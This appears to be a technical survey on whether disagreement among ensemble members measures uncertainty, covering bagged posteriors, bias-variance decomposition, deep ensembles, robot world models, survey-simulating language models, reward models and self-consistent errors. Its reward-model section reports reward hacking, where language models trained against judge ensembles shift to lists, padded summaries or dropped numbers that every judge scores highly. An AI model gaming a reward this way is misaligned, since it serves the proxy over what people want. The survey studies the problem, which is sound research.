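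The other analysis used brain scans to infer which of three regions receives the sound when people listen to speech. The published probability for one region was 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, that region was still favored most often, but a noticeable share of resamples conclusively supported another region. Inconclusive results were rare. Resampling only approximates the variation between real studies, especially with 25 subjects, but a conclusion with a probability of 1.00 should hold after a modest change in the subjects.

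### Averaging over resampled data

If the winner changes from one resample to the next, an analyst can average over the resamples. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, develop this method, which biologists had tried on evolutionary trees since 2002. It has three steps:

1. Draw M observations at random, with replacement, from the N in the data set.
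2. Compute the ordinary posterior probabilities of the models from this resample.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and average the probabilities.

If a fair coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior odds are 1.5^40, or 11 million to 1, in favour of a heads probability of 0.6 over one of 0.4. About a fifth of data sets are at least this unbalanced. In resamples of 1,000 tosses, the number of heads varies around 520 with a standard deviation of 16, so about one resample in ten has more tails than heads and favours 0.4. The bagged posterior averages over these resamples and gives 0.6 a probability of about 90%.

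Huggins and Miller prove that with M = N, the bagged probability of either of two equally wrong models becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as the data set grows. One of the models then gets more than 99% in only 2% of large data sets. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than its square root, the probability converges to 1/2. They recommend M = N^0.95 as a default, and M = N^0.75 when the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful. For the coin with 520 heads, using resamples of N^0.75, or 178 tosses, lowers the probability of the model with a 0.6 chance of heads to about 69%.

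The method also helps when one model is better. For 0.42 against 0.6, with 1,000 tosses and M = N, their large-sample formula implies that the method reduces the chance of the worse model getting more than 99% from 14.8% to between 0.1% and 0.2%. Some of the benefit comes from resampling itself. Biologists have long measured support for a tree by the share of resamples in which it fits best. In *The asymptotic behavior of bootstrap support values in molecular phylogenetics*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that this share does not concentrate at 0 and 1 either. It still varies from one large data set to another, so strong support for a wrong tree remains likely.

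Huggins and Miller tested bagging on mitochondrial sequences from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five evolutionary models. For each model, they took the smallest set of trees containing 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set had almost no overlap with any of the others. After bagging, every pair of sets overlapped, typically by 30% to 50% of the probability. More spread-out posteriors overlap more easily, so they also checked that most of the bagged posteriors gave substantial probability to the two trees favoured by the most complex DNA model. That model may itself be wrong, so the test is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

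Bagging takes about 100 times as much computation as a single posterior, although the resamples can run in parallel. When one of the models is correct, bagging also gives that model somewhat less probability than it should. The theory covers only independent observations. Time series need a different kind of resampling, such as the block resampling that Oelrich and colleagues used, and Huggins and Miller leave the theory for that case to future work.

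### Errors that every model shares

Resampling approximates the variation between data sets, so it can't detect an error that is the same in all of them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.40 and 0.42. The ordinary posterior gives the 0.42 model a probability of 99.94%, and bagging with M = N lowers this only to 99.86%. Nearly every resample favours the 0.42 model because it is the better of the two, so the forecast is still about 0.42 for a coin that lands heads half the time.

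The same limit applies to the parameters of a single model. *Reproducible parameter inference using bagged posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2024) points out that a misspecified model can give contradictory posteriors on independent data sets. In the commute example, the intervals from two separate sets of 100 trips fail to overlap about 36% of the time. Bagging widens the interval from ±1 minute to ±3.1 minutes, which makes such conflicts very rare, but it does not move the centre.

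Huggins and Miller also use bagging to detect misspecification. If a model is correct and M = N, the bagged variance of a parameter should be twice the ordinary posterior variance v. Their mismatch index is

1 − 2v / (bagged variance)

It is near 0 for a correct model and positive for an overconfident one, and their suggested threshold for concern is 0.3. The commute model scores 0.8. The complex DNA model used as the benchmark for the whales scores 0.84, which weakens that check.

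A low score is less informative. For the straight line fitted to a curve, with the noise level estimated from the data, the index is about 0 for the height of the line at x = 0.5 and 0.09 at x = 2. Both values are well below the threshold, even though the line at x = 2 is too low by almost the same amount in every resample. The index does not detect this error because it compares only widths.

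## Reading the disagreement between ensemble members

In the last example, comparing the resamples could not reveal the line's error at x = 2, because they all shared it. The same problem can arise in any ensemble. A standard breakdown of prediction error shows which part can be measured by the disagreement between members.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the outcome y at an input x is f(x) plus noise that averages zero and has variance σ². A trained model predicts f̂(x). This prediction would change with a new training set, and a neural network's prediction would also change with new random starting weights. Let m(x) be the average prediction over all the training sets and random starts that the analyst could have had. The error on a new outcome is then

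y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − f̂)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average zero because the new outcome's noise is independent of the training data, m − f̂ averages zero by the definition of m, and f − m is a fixed number. This leaves

average squared error = σ² + (f − m)² + variance of f̂

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Disagreement cannot measure the bias. If every member's forecast rose by 15 minutes, the bias would change by 15 minutes, but the differences between members would stay the same.

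Disagreement may also miss part of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues split the variance into a procedural part, which comes from random choices during training, and a data part, which comes from having one training set and not another:

variance of f̂ = average variance between random starts on one data set + variance between data sets of the average over starts

In the standard deep ensemble, all members learn from the same data, so their disagreement estimates only the procedural variance. Averaging five members cuts that variance to a fifth but leaves the data variance and the bias unchanged.

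For squared error, disagreement is exactly the amount by which averaging improves on a typical member. Suppose five members forecast commutes of 33, 34, 35, 36 and 37 minutes, which have a variance of 2. If the trip takes 50 minutes, the members' squared errors average 227 and the averaged forecast's squared error is 225. If it takes 35 minutes, the figures are 2 and 0. The difference is 2 both times, although one forecast is perfect and the other is 15 minutes off. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) use the same identity for classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

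### An ensemble of straight lines

Return to the 10,000 points from the curve x², with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and train each member of an ensemble of straight lines on a different resample. At x = 0.5, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.00125, and they are all too high by about 0.083. The terms of the decomposition are as follows:

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
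| Noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared bias | 0.0069 | 4.69 |
| Variance | 0.0000016 | 0.000052 |

The squared bias is 41% of the average squared error at x = 0.5 and more than 99% at x = 2. The variance's share is about 0.01% or less at x = 0.5 and even smaller at x = 2. Resampling captures the variance correctly in this example. An ensemble that relied on random starts would do worse, because the 10,000 points have only one best-fitting line. Every member would converge to that line, so the disagreement would be zero.

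Some of the bias can show up elsewhere in the uncertainty estimate. The networks in a deep ensemble also output a noise variance σ̂², and they learn it by minimizing

(y − f̂)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

For a fixed prediction f̂, this loss is smallest on average when σ̂² equals the average squared distance between the outcomes and the prediction, σ² + (f − f̂)². If the line stays where it is and σ̂² can vary freely with x, the estimated noise variance at x = 0.5 is 0.0169 instead of 0.01, and an interval for a new outcome is about wide enough there. But the analyst would read the extra width as randomness that no model could remove, when a curved model would remove it. At x = 2, the network has no outcomes from which to learn that its squared error is 4.69.

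The usual formula for an ensemble's total variance adds the candidates' average variance (the aleatoric term) to the variance of their means (the epistemic term), but it leaves out bias. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives a fuller version by averaging the loss over outcomes that the model itself generates. For squared error, this adds a bias term equal to the squared distance between the ensemble's mean and the true mean. The paper derives similar three-part sums for other losses, including the log loss common in classification. The aleatoric and epistemic terms can be computed from the model's outputs alone, but computing the bias term requires the true distribution.

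### Why flexible networks can share an error

Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias into approximation error, which is the gap between the truth and the best candidate in the model, and estimation bias, which is the gap between that candidate and the average result of training. The straight line's bias is all approximation error, but a large neural network's may be almost all estimation bias.

Regularization is one reason ensemble members can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose the truth is a line through the origin with slope 2, and the model contains every line through the origin. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 data points whose squared inputs average 1. Across data sets, the least squares slopes average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding a penalty of 25 times the squared slope to the sum of squared errors lowers the average to 1.6 and the standard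 deviation to 0.08. The penalty reduces the spread of the estimates but introduces a bias of 0.4, which is five times that spread.

More data removes this bias if the penalty stays at 25. With 10,000 points, the average slope would be 1.995. But if the analyst adds a fixed penalty to the average error instead of the total, the equivalent penalty on the total grows in proportion to the data. The average slope then stays at 1.6 while the standard deviation falls to 0.008, so the bias becomes 50 times the spread even though the true slope is among the candidates.

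Other shared choices can have similar effects. If the data contain no information about the weather, more random starts won't help a network learn which days the colleague takes the bus. Members with the same architecture, loss function and stopping rule can also miss the same features of a curve.

### A test on a curve with known noise

Jiménez and colleagues tested deep ensembles on simulated data, where they knew both the true curve and the noise. The curve goes through more than seven full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.4, then changes smoothly up to x = 1. The noise has standard deviation x², so it is almost absent near x = 0 and large near x = 1. Fewer than a fifth of the inputs fall in the wavy region.

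An ensemble of ten networks did not fit the waves. It estimated far too much noise on the left, and its members disagreed little there, so a reader would have concluded that the outcomes were random and that the model had little uncertainty about their average. With more training data, the members disagreed even less, but the ensemble still overestimated the noise there.

The researchers drew 20 separate data sets and trained ten networks on each to find out how much variance the ensemble should have shown. The table compares the variance among these 200 networks with the disagreement among the ensemble's members. All figures are averages over the test inputs.

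| Training points | Ensemble's bias | Ensemble's disagreement (variance) | Variance among the 200 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| 500 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

The variances are in squared units of the outcome, so comparing them with the bias requires converting them to standard deviations. The standard deviation across ensemble members is about 0.08 with 100 data points and 0.06 with 500, well below the bias in both cases. The ensemble's variance was also only about a sixth of the full variance with 100 points and a third with 500. When the researchers removed the data part from the full variance, what remained was much closer to the ensemble's variance.

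They attribute the bias on the left to regularization. That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other possible causes, such as a shortage of data in a difficult region. The loss function may also contribute. It divides each squared error by σ̂², so once a network assigns a large noise variance to a region, training does less to improve its predictions there.

Not every method reported too little variance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from an approximate posterior over the weights, gave an average of 2.1 with 100 points, about 50 times the variance among the 200 networks. Jiménez and colleagues interpret high values from such methods as a sign that the networks had failed to learn the curve, not as a better estimate of the variance.

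They repeated the comparison on New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and the rest, about a quarter, came from the data. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips, which leaves out the data part, gave a variance of 0.0083, close to the procedural part but only about two thirds of the total.

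Bias is harder to measure in the taxi data because nobody knows the true average duration of each kind of trip. The researchers estimated the real noise with networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, so their estimate also includes any persistent bias in those networks.

### Rescaling the disagreement

An analyst could try to correct an ensemble by multiplying its disagreement by a constant. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers, with a second constant for the members' own uncertainty, and chooses both constants using held-out data. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues argue that one constant for the total is not enough, because an ensemble with too much regularization usually overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. Decreasing the total would then cause overconfidence far from the training data, and increasing it would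 cause underconfidence where the noise dominates.

Multiplying the spread by a constant can help if the members disagree too little everywhere but disagree more where the error is larger. Heiss and colleagues note that this adjustment has little effect where the members almost perfectly agree. It can also fail when the members share an error, as in the straight-line ensemble. To equal the error, that ensemble's spread would need to be 67 times as large at x = 0.5 and 300 times as large at x = 2, but it needs no increase at x = 0.21, where the line crosses the curve. No single constant fits all three points, and one chosen on data between 0 and 1 would be far too small at x = 2.

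### What large networks disagree about

Early work on deep ensembles assumed that the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues (2022) tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and three trained on the larger ImageNet. They compared photographs from the original collections with shifted ones, such as blurred images or images of the same categories from another source.

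The members disagreed more on the shifted images, but single networks were also less sure of those images. Among images on which single networks were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for original and shifted images. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or were not statistically significant. For these shifts, disagreement gave little warning beyond the members' own probabilities.

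The researchers also found that the more ensemble members disagreed on an image, the more a larger network tended to improve the prediction for it. An ensemble of four networks and a single network four times as wide had similar accuracy and tended to improve predictions on the same images.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a second study by the same group, tested what happens when training rewards or penalizes disagreement between ensemble members. Across nearly 600 ensembles, rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and penalizing it was often harmless for the large ones. The researchers explain that large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so members that disagree more must often move away from a correct answer. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, the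 best ones combined powerful networks that disagreed little. An ensemble whose members disagree less may therefore be more accurate, but low disagreement alone doesn't show whether they agree because they are right.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) later gave a mathematical explanation for the link with larger networks. It studies random-feature models, which resemble neural networks with only the last layer trained. Each model computes random features of the input and fits a weighted sum of them to the data. With more features than data points, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and training picks the set with the smallest weights overall.

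They proved that the average of infinitely many such models equals one model with infinitely many features. The proof assumes that the features do not have very heavy tails and that they are varied enough for each model to fit any set of training outcomes exactly. The variance among the members is therefore

average of (prediction of a finite model − prediction of the infinite model)²

Disagreement in such an ensemble measures how much a prediction would change if the model had unlimited capacity. That unlimited model would still be fit to the same data, and the disagreement does not include its error.

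For features with a Gaussian distribution, Dern and colleagues obtain a simpler expression. With n data points and F features, the variance at an input is

(Gaussian-process variance at that input) × (squared size of the fitted function) / (F − n − 1)

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior over whole curves, and its posterior variance is larger where the data constrain the curve less. In this special case, disagreement between ensemble members ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian calculation, but its size also depends on the number of features. With the same six data points, going from 200 features to 2,000 makes the variance between members about ten times smaller.

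The ranking can also fail with other features. For rectified linear features, which are common in neural networks, the ensemble variance in their experiments differed substantially from the Gaussian-process variance across the input range. Their theorem covers only models in which just the last layer is trained, and they acknowledge that such models cannot fully explain neural networks. In experiments with ordinary networks on 12,000 housing records, ensembles and single larger networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors.

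### The effect of the starting weights

In random-feature models, the members differ because they use different features. Young studied an even simpler case, in which the members use the same features but start from different weights. Each member is a linear model with more weights than data points, trained on noiseless data by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

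Suppose there are two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and outcome 3. The example involves only the first weight, so training sets that weight to 3 in every member and leaves the second at its random starting value. At a new input (1, 2), each member predicts 3 plus twice that starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the predictions have standard deviation 2α. With the same data, the spread is therefore 0.2 when α is 0.1 and 2 when α is 1.

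In general, gradient descent changes the weights only along combinations of the training inputs. Young's formula for the variance at a new input is

ensemble variance = α² × squared length of the part of the new input that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce

The length depends on where the data are, so disagreement is zero at inputs where the training data fully determine the prediction. But the analyst sets α, usually to make training work well rather than to express uncertainty.

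Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 members, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples. The formula's median error was 1.9% across starting scales that differed by a factor of about 300. Sampling variation alone would produce about this much error in an average over the ten repetitions. The check confirms the algebra for linear models but doesn't show how closely real networks follow the formula.

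Young also proves a result for the opposite case, in which training always leads to the same predictor. Disagreement then goes to zero, even if the analyst still doesn't know the answer, as with the hidden bit.

### When disagreement is useful

The same linear model also shows how an ensemble can give a correct Bayesian answer. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance has the same formula with τ in place of α. When α equals τ, each trained member is a random draw from the posterior. In the example with two weights, suppose the true second weight is 5, so the correct prediction is 13. With τ = 5, an ensemble with starting weights drawn from the prior predicts 3 with a standard deviation of 10, so the correct value is one standard deviation away. With starting weights of size 0.1, the prediction is still 3, but the standard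 deviation is 0.2.

Young credits this idea to a 2018 paper by Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer. For an ensemble to sample a posterior this way, the starting weights must come from the prior, and training must keep each member tied to its own starting point. Ordinary deep ensembles are not designed to meet either condition. An ensemble that meets both still samples the posterior of its own model, so any mechanism missing from the model is also missing from the samples.

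Disagreement can also rank predictions by their likely error if that error comes mainly from variance. If the true curve in the earlier example had been a straight line, the fitted line's typical error would have been about five times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0.5, and the spread of an ensemble trained on resamples would have shown about the same ratio. Because the true curve is not straight, the ranking can be wrong even within the range of the data. At x = 0.21, the members' spread is about 0.0019 and the error is almost zero. At x = 0.5, the spread is smaller, about 0.00125, but the error is 0.083.

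An ensemble trained on one data set can rank predictions well by uncertainty even though it leaves out data variance, the variation that comes from training on different samples. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, inputs with high procedural variance, which comes from randomness in training, also tended to have high data variance. Procedural variance alone was therefore a reasonable guide to where the total variance was large, although it underestimated the total.

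The number of members limits how precise such a ranking can be. If predictions follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from five members has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance, compared with about 20% for 50 members. Small differences in disagreement between two inputs therefore mean little in an ensemble of the usual size.

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Treating the estimates as lower bounds suits the deep ensembles they tested, but the bound does not always hold. Large starting weights can make ensemble members disagree by more than the real uncertainty, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo greatly overestimated the variance in their simulation.

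An analyst can use held-out data to measure the total error in the region they cover, but needs more information to separate bias from noise. At x = 0.5, the straight line's average squared error on new outcomes is about 0.017. An analyst who knows that the noise variance is 0.01 can tell that noise doesn't account for all of that error. Otherwise, the analyst could estimate the noise variance by collecting several outcomes at the same input, since their scatter does not depend on the line.

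## How disagreement has performed in simulators, reward models and language models

Disagreement can show which predictions are more uncertain and still understate how uncertain they are, as it did in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues. The ranking and the size of the disagreement therefore need separate tests. Suppose three predictions have spreads of 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 10, 20 and 30. The spreads rank the errors perfectly, but an interval of one spread on either side of each prediction misses the true value every time.

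### A simulator of a walking robot

A learned simulator, or world model, is a network that predicts how a system will respond to an action. Engineers can train a robot's controller inside one without risking the robot, but the controller may learn moves that work only because the simulator is wrong. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, simulates a four-legged robot. A follow-up by the same researchers adds an ensemble of five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the controller's reward to discourage moves that the simulator predicts badly.

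Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this ensemble on ten recorded 20-second episodes. Singh measured how well disagreement ranked the errors using Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. For forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Errors grow as a forecast goes on, so the step number alone would rank them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better at every forecast length from 8 steps up.

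The stated sizes were far too small. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval of one standard deviation on either side should contain the truth 68% of the time. These intervals contained it 16% of the time one step ahead and only 4.6% of the time over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps. The weight on the reward penalty can make up for a constant factor, but not for one that changes with the length of the forecast.

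Two features of the design limit the disagreement. First, the five predictors share a trunk, a recurrent network that condenses the robot's recent history into one set of numbers. Each predictor adds only a small network of its own, so 89% of its parameters are shared with the others. If the trunk discards some information about the robot's motion, none of the five can use it, and they can all make the same error.

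The other is the averaged rollout. To forecast many steps, a simulator feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The released code averages the five predictions and gives all five predictors this average, so they start every step from the same state. Suppose the predictors move the robot forward by 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres per step. With averaging, their positions after 100 steps differ only by the last step's disagreement, a standard deviation of 1.4 millimetres. If each predictor continued from its own forecast, the standard deviation would be 141 millimetres.

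Singh tried separate rollouts, and also trained new ensembles with and without a shared trunk. The table gives one-standard-deviation coverage at 100 steps.

| Ensemble | Rollout | Test trajectories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, five members, shared trunk | Averaged | 20 | 4.6% |
| Released, five members, shared trunk | Separate | 20 | 33% |
| Retrained, five members, shared trunk | Separate | 20 | 42% |
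| Retrained, three separate networks | Separate | 20 | 48% |
| Retrained, five members, shared trunk | Separate | 4 | 46% |
| Retrained, five separate networks | Separate | 4 | 60% |

Changing the rollout made the largest difference and needed no retraining. Separate networks added 6 percentage points on the larger test and 14 on the smaller one, but four trajectories are too few for a firm conclusion. The five separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so the gain may not come only from splitting the trunk. None of the ensembles reached 68%, as expected if separately trained networks still share some of their errors.

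Each predictor also outputs a noise estimate σ, which could have made up for some of the missing width. The follow-up paper took its small values as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness. Singh found another explanation in the training code. The code draws a random value from the predicted bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and penalizes its squared distance from the actual outcome y. Averaged over the random draws, this penalty is

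(μ − y)² + σ²

The penalty is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the outcomes are. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the estimates were 22 times too small. When Singh switched to the Gaussian log-likelihood, they were almost exactly right.

These results come from one robot with one way of walking, and from one data set. Singh could not find out whether the released model had trained on the same ten episodes. Singh also did not train a controller, so how much harm the narrow intervals do in practice is unknown. Rescaling the spread separately for each forecast length brought one-standard-deviation coverage close to 68% for the released model, but at 100 steps the two-standard-deviation intervals still covered only 84% instead of 95%.

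### Familiar and random actions

A high rank correlation in one setting may not hold in another. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five latent world models of Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Such models predict changes in a compact numerical summary of the camera images instead of the images themselves. The five models started from different random weights but used the same fixed network to summarize the images.

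The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the situations and actions came from a controller performing the task, but only 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) when they came from random behaviour. The random data were farther from the predictors' training data, so disagreement stopped ranking errors where a warning would have been most useful. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting situations and the later actions independently and found that either change alone worsened the ranking.

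One remedy is to add a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. Vakalis gave this distance and the disagreement equal weight, and the combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for the original five predictors. In two other families of world models, adding the distance lowered the rank correlation with error, from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. The test covered only one formula and one task, so other corrections may do better, but an analyst would have to check them for each new model.

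Vakalis also cites a 2026 study by Berger and colleagues in which disagreement sometimes fell during a forecast while the physical error grew. In those cases, disagreement would rank the later, worse predictions as safer. Singh's walking robot did not show this pattern, and the difference is another reason to measure the ranking on the simulator and inputs one plans to use.

### Simulated survey respondents

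Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. When they use several models as an ensemble, disagreement among the models could show which results still need a human survey. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with six models, 60 questions from international opinion surveys and 12 countries. It distinguishes a level, the share of people in a country who choose an answer, from a contrast, the difference between two countries' shares.

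An estimate is invalid if it is more than 10 percentage points from the human value. Both the human survey and the simulation have sampling error, so Zerhoudi put a 95% interval around each estimated error and gave one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the whole interval is within 10 points of zero. An error of 3 points with a standard error of 2 meets this condition.
- Contradicted: the whole interval is more than 10 points from zero. An error of 15 points with a standard error of 2 qualifies.
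- Unresolved: the interval includes errors on both sides of the limit, as with an error of 15 points and a standard error of 4.

The invalidity rate is the share of contradicted estimates among those with one of the first two verdicts.

Zerhoudi measured how often models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one. This statistic, the AUC, is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.87 for contrasts, such as the difference in support for a policy between Germany and Japan, and 0.71 for levels, such as the support in one country. If all six models overstate support by 15 points in both countries, both levels are wrong but the contrast is right. In Zerhoudi's data, the models shared 58% of the variance of their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Contrasts cancel this constant part, so a larger share of the remaining error is specific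 to individual models and can appear as disagreement.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Zerhoudi used human answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error for each answer option, then subtracted that error from the simulated levels in the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction moved all six models equally, so their disagreement did not change.

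Next, Zerhoudi removed the fifth of contrasts with the most disagreement, as if sending them to a human survey. Invalidity among the rest fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%. Disagreement was quite good at picking out contrasts to remove. The published verdicts imply that about 62% of those removed were contradicted, 36% were unresolved and only about 2% were supported. But 32% of all contrasts were contradicted, so removing a fifth could not eliminate them. If we count every contrast equally, the invalidity rate started at 62%. A perfect ranking would have reduced it to 39%, and disagreement reduced it to about 51%. About half of the remaining contrasts were also unresolved, so a researcher could not treat contrasts with less disagreement as reliable.

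The AUC of 0.87 may also overstate how well disagreement works for a typical survey result. When Zerhoudi kept only the answer the models chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels, possibly because the full data include many answers that almost nobody chooses. Models can easily agree on these and be right, which makes disagreement look more informative than it is for popular answers.

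### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, then train the language model to get high scores. Reward hacking occurs when this training produces responses that score well but are not good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as a problem of decision-making under model misspecification, because the language model optimizes a learned proxy for what people want.

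In an early test of ensembles as a defence, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five networks on general text from different random starts, then trained five reward models from each. On new data like the training data, the 25 models had nearly equal accuracy, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. The reward models disagreed more on responses from language models trained with one of them as the reward, especially when the reward models came from different pretrained networks.

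That disagreement was useful in one test, where the researchers had a language model write several summaries of a post and used reward models to select the best. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble of five built on one pretrained network, and 90% with five built on different ones. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. When the researchers used a different language model as the evaluator, they found more reward hacking.

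Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more diverse ensembles. About 8% of the responses in a chat assistant's preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

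Later work has tried to measure how much the members share. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 1.8. The estimate depends on the reference used to measure errors, which was another learned judge. They show that independent noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel, which would make 1.5 too low. If the reference instead shares the panel's errors, they cancel in the comparison and 1.5 is too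 high.

Choosing the highest-scoring response makes shared errors more harmful. Suppose a language model writes 32 equally good responses, and all the judges make the same error on any given response, with errors normally distributed across responses. The highest-scoring response will have an error about two standard deviations above average, and the judges will agree perfectly on its score.

Afrin and Shihab ran a test with a more reliable reference, the correct answers to school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five judges scored them. At least one solution was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points,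 with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen solutions. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the numbers may be quite different for stronger models.

Ensembles have also done poorly at choosing which data to label. Afrin and Shihab report that in a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, selecting examples by disagreement did not beat random selection, and estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the ensemble members shared a pretrained network, which fits the later finding that using different pretrained networks helps.

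Current reward models still share some biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public benchmark at the time, on plain answers and answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

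An older reward model favoured long correct answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the earlier bias and overcorrected. An ensemble of old and new models could reveal this error through disagreement, but one built only from older models might not, because the preference for length comes partly from the human labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference data sets, so models trained on such labels can all learn to favour length.

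### Errors that a language model repeats

Asking a language model the same question several times takes less computation than training several models to compare. The answers vary because the model generates its words partly at random. All of them come from one set of weights, so their agreement provides even less independent evidence than agreement between separately trained models, though developers often treat a stable answer as more reliable.

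Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this check misses. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. In nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If a larger model gets more questions right, its stable answers are still more likely to be right than a smaller model's, but resampling misses a larger share of its errors.

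The researchers tested four kinds of error detectors on science and trivia questions, using models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. They again used the AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a correct one.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
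| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of the sampled answers vary. Of the three methods that need no training, it was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples, but it did no better than chance on most self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning, and no correct answer can score lower. Correct answers that vary a little can even score as more suspicious than the errors.

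A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize errors from the numbers the language model computes internally. It did better because it does not depend on variation between samples, but it must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The values in the table are for probes trained and tested on the same kind of question. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one data set and tested them on the other, the values for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.79.

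Adding a second language model helped further. The researchers gave it the first model's question and answer, trained another probe on its internal activity and combined the two scores. The AUC for self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 on the same kind of question and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other kind. The researchers tried this because two models rarely repeated the same mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors.

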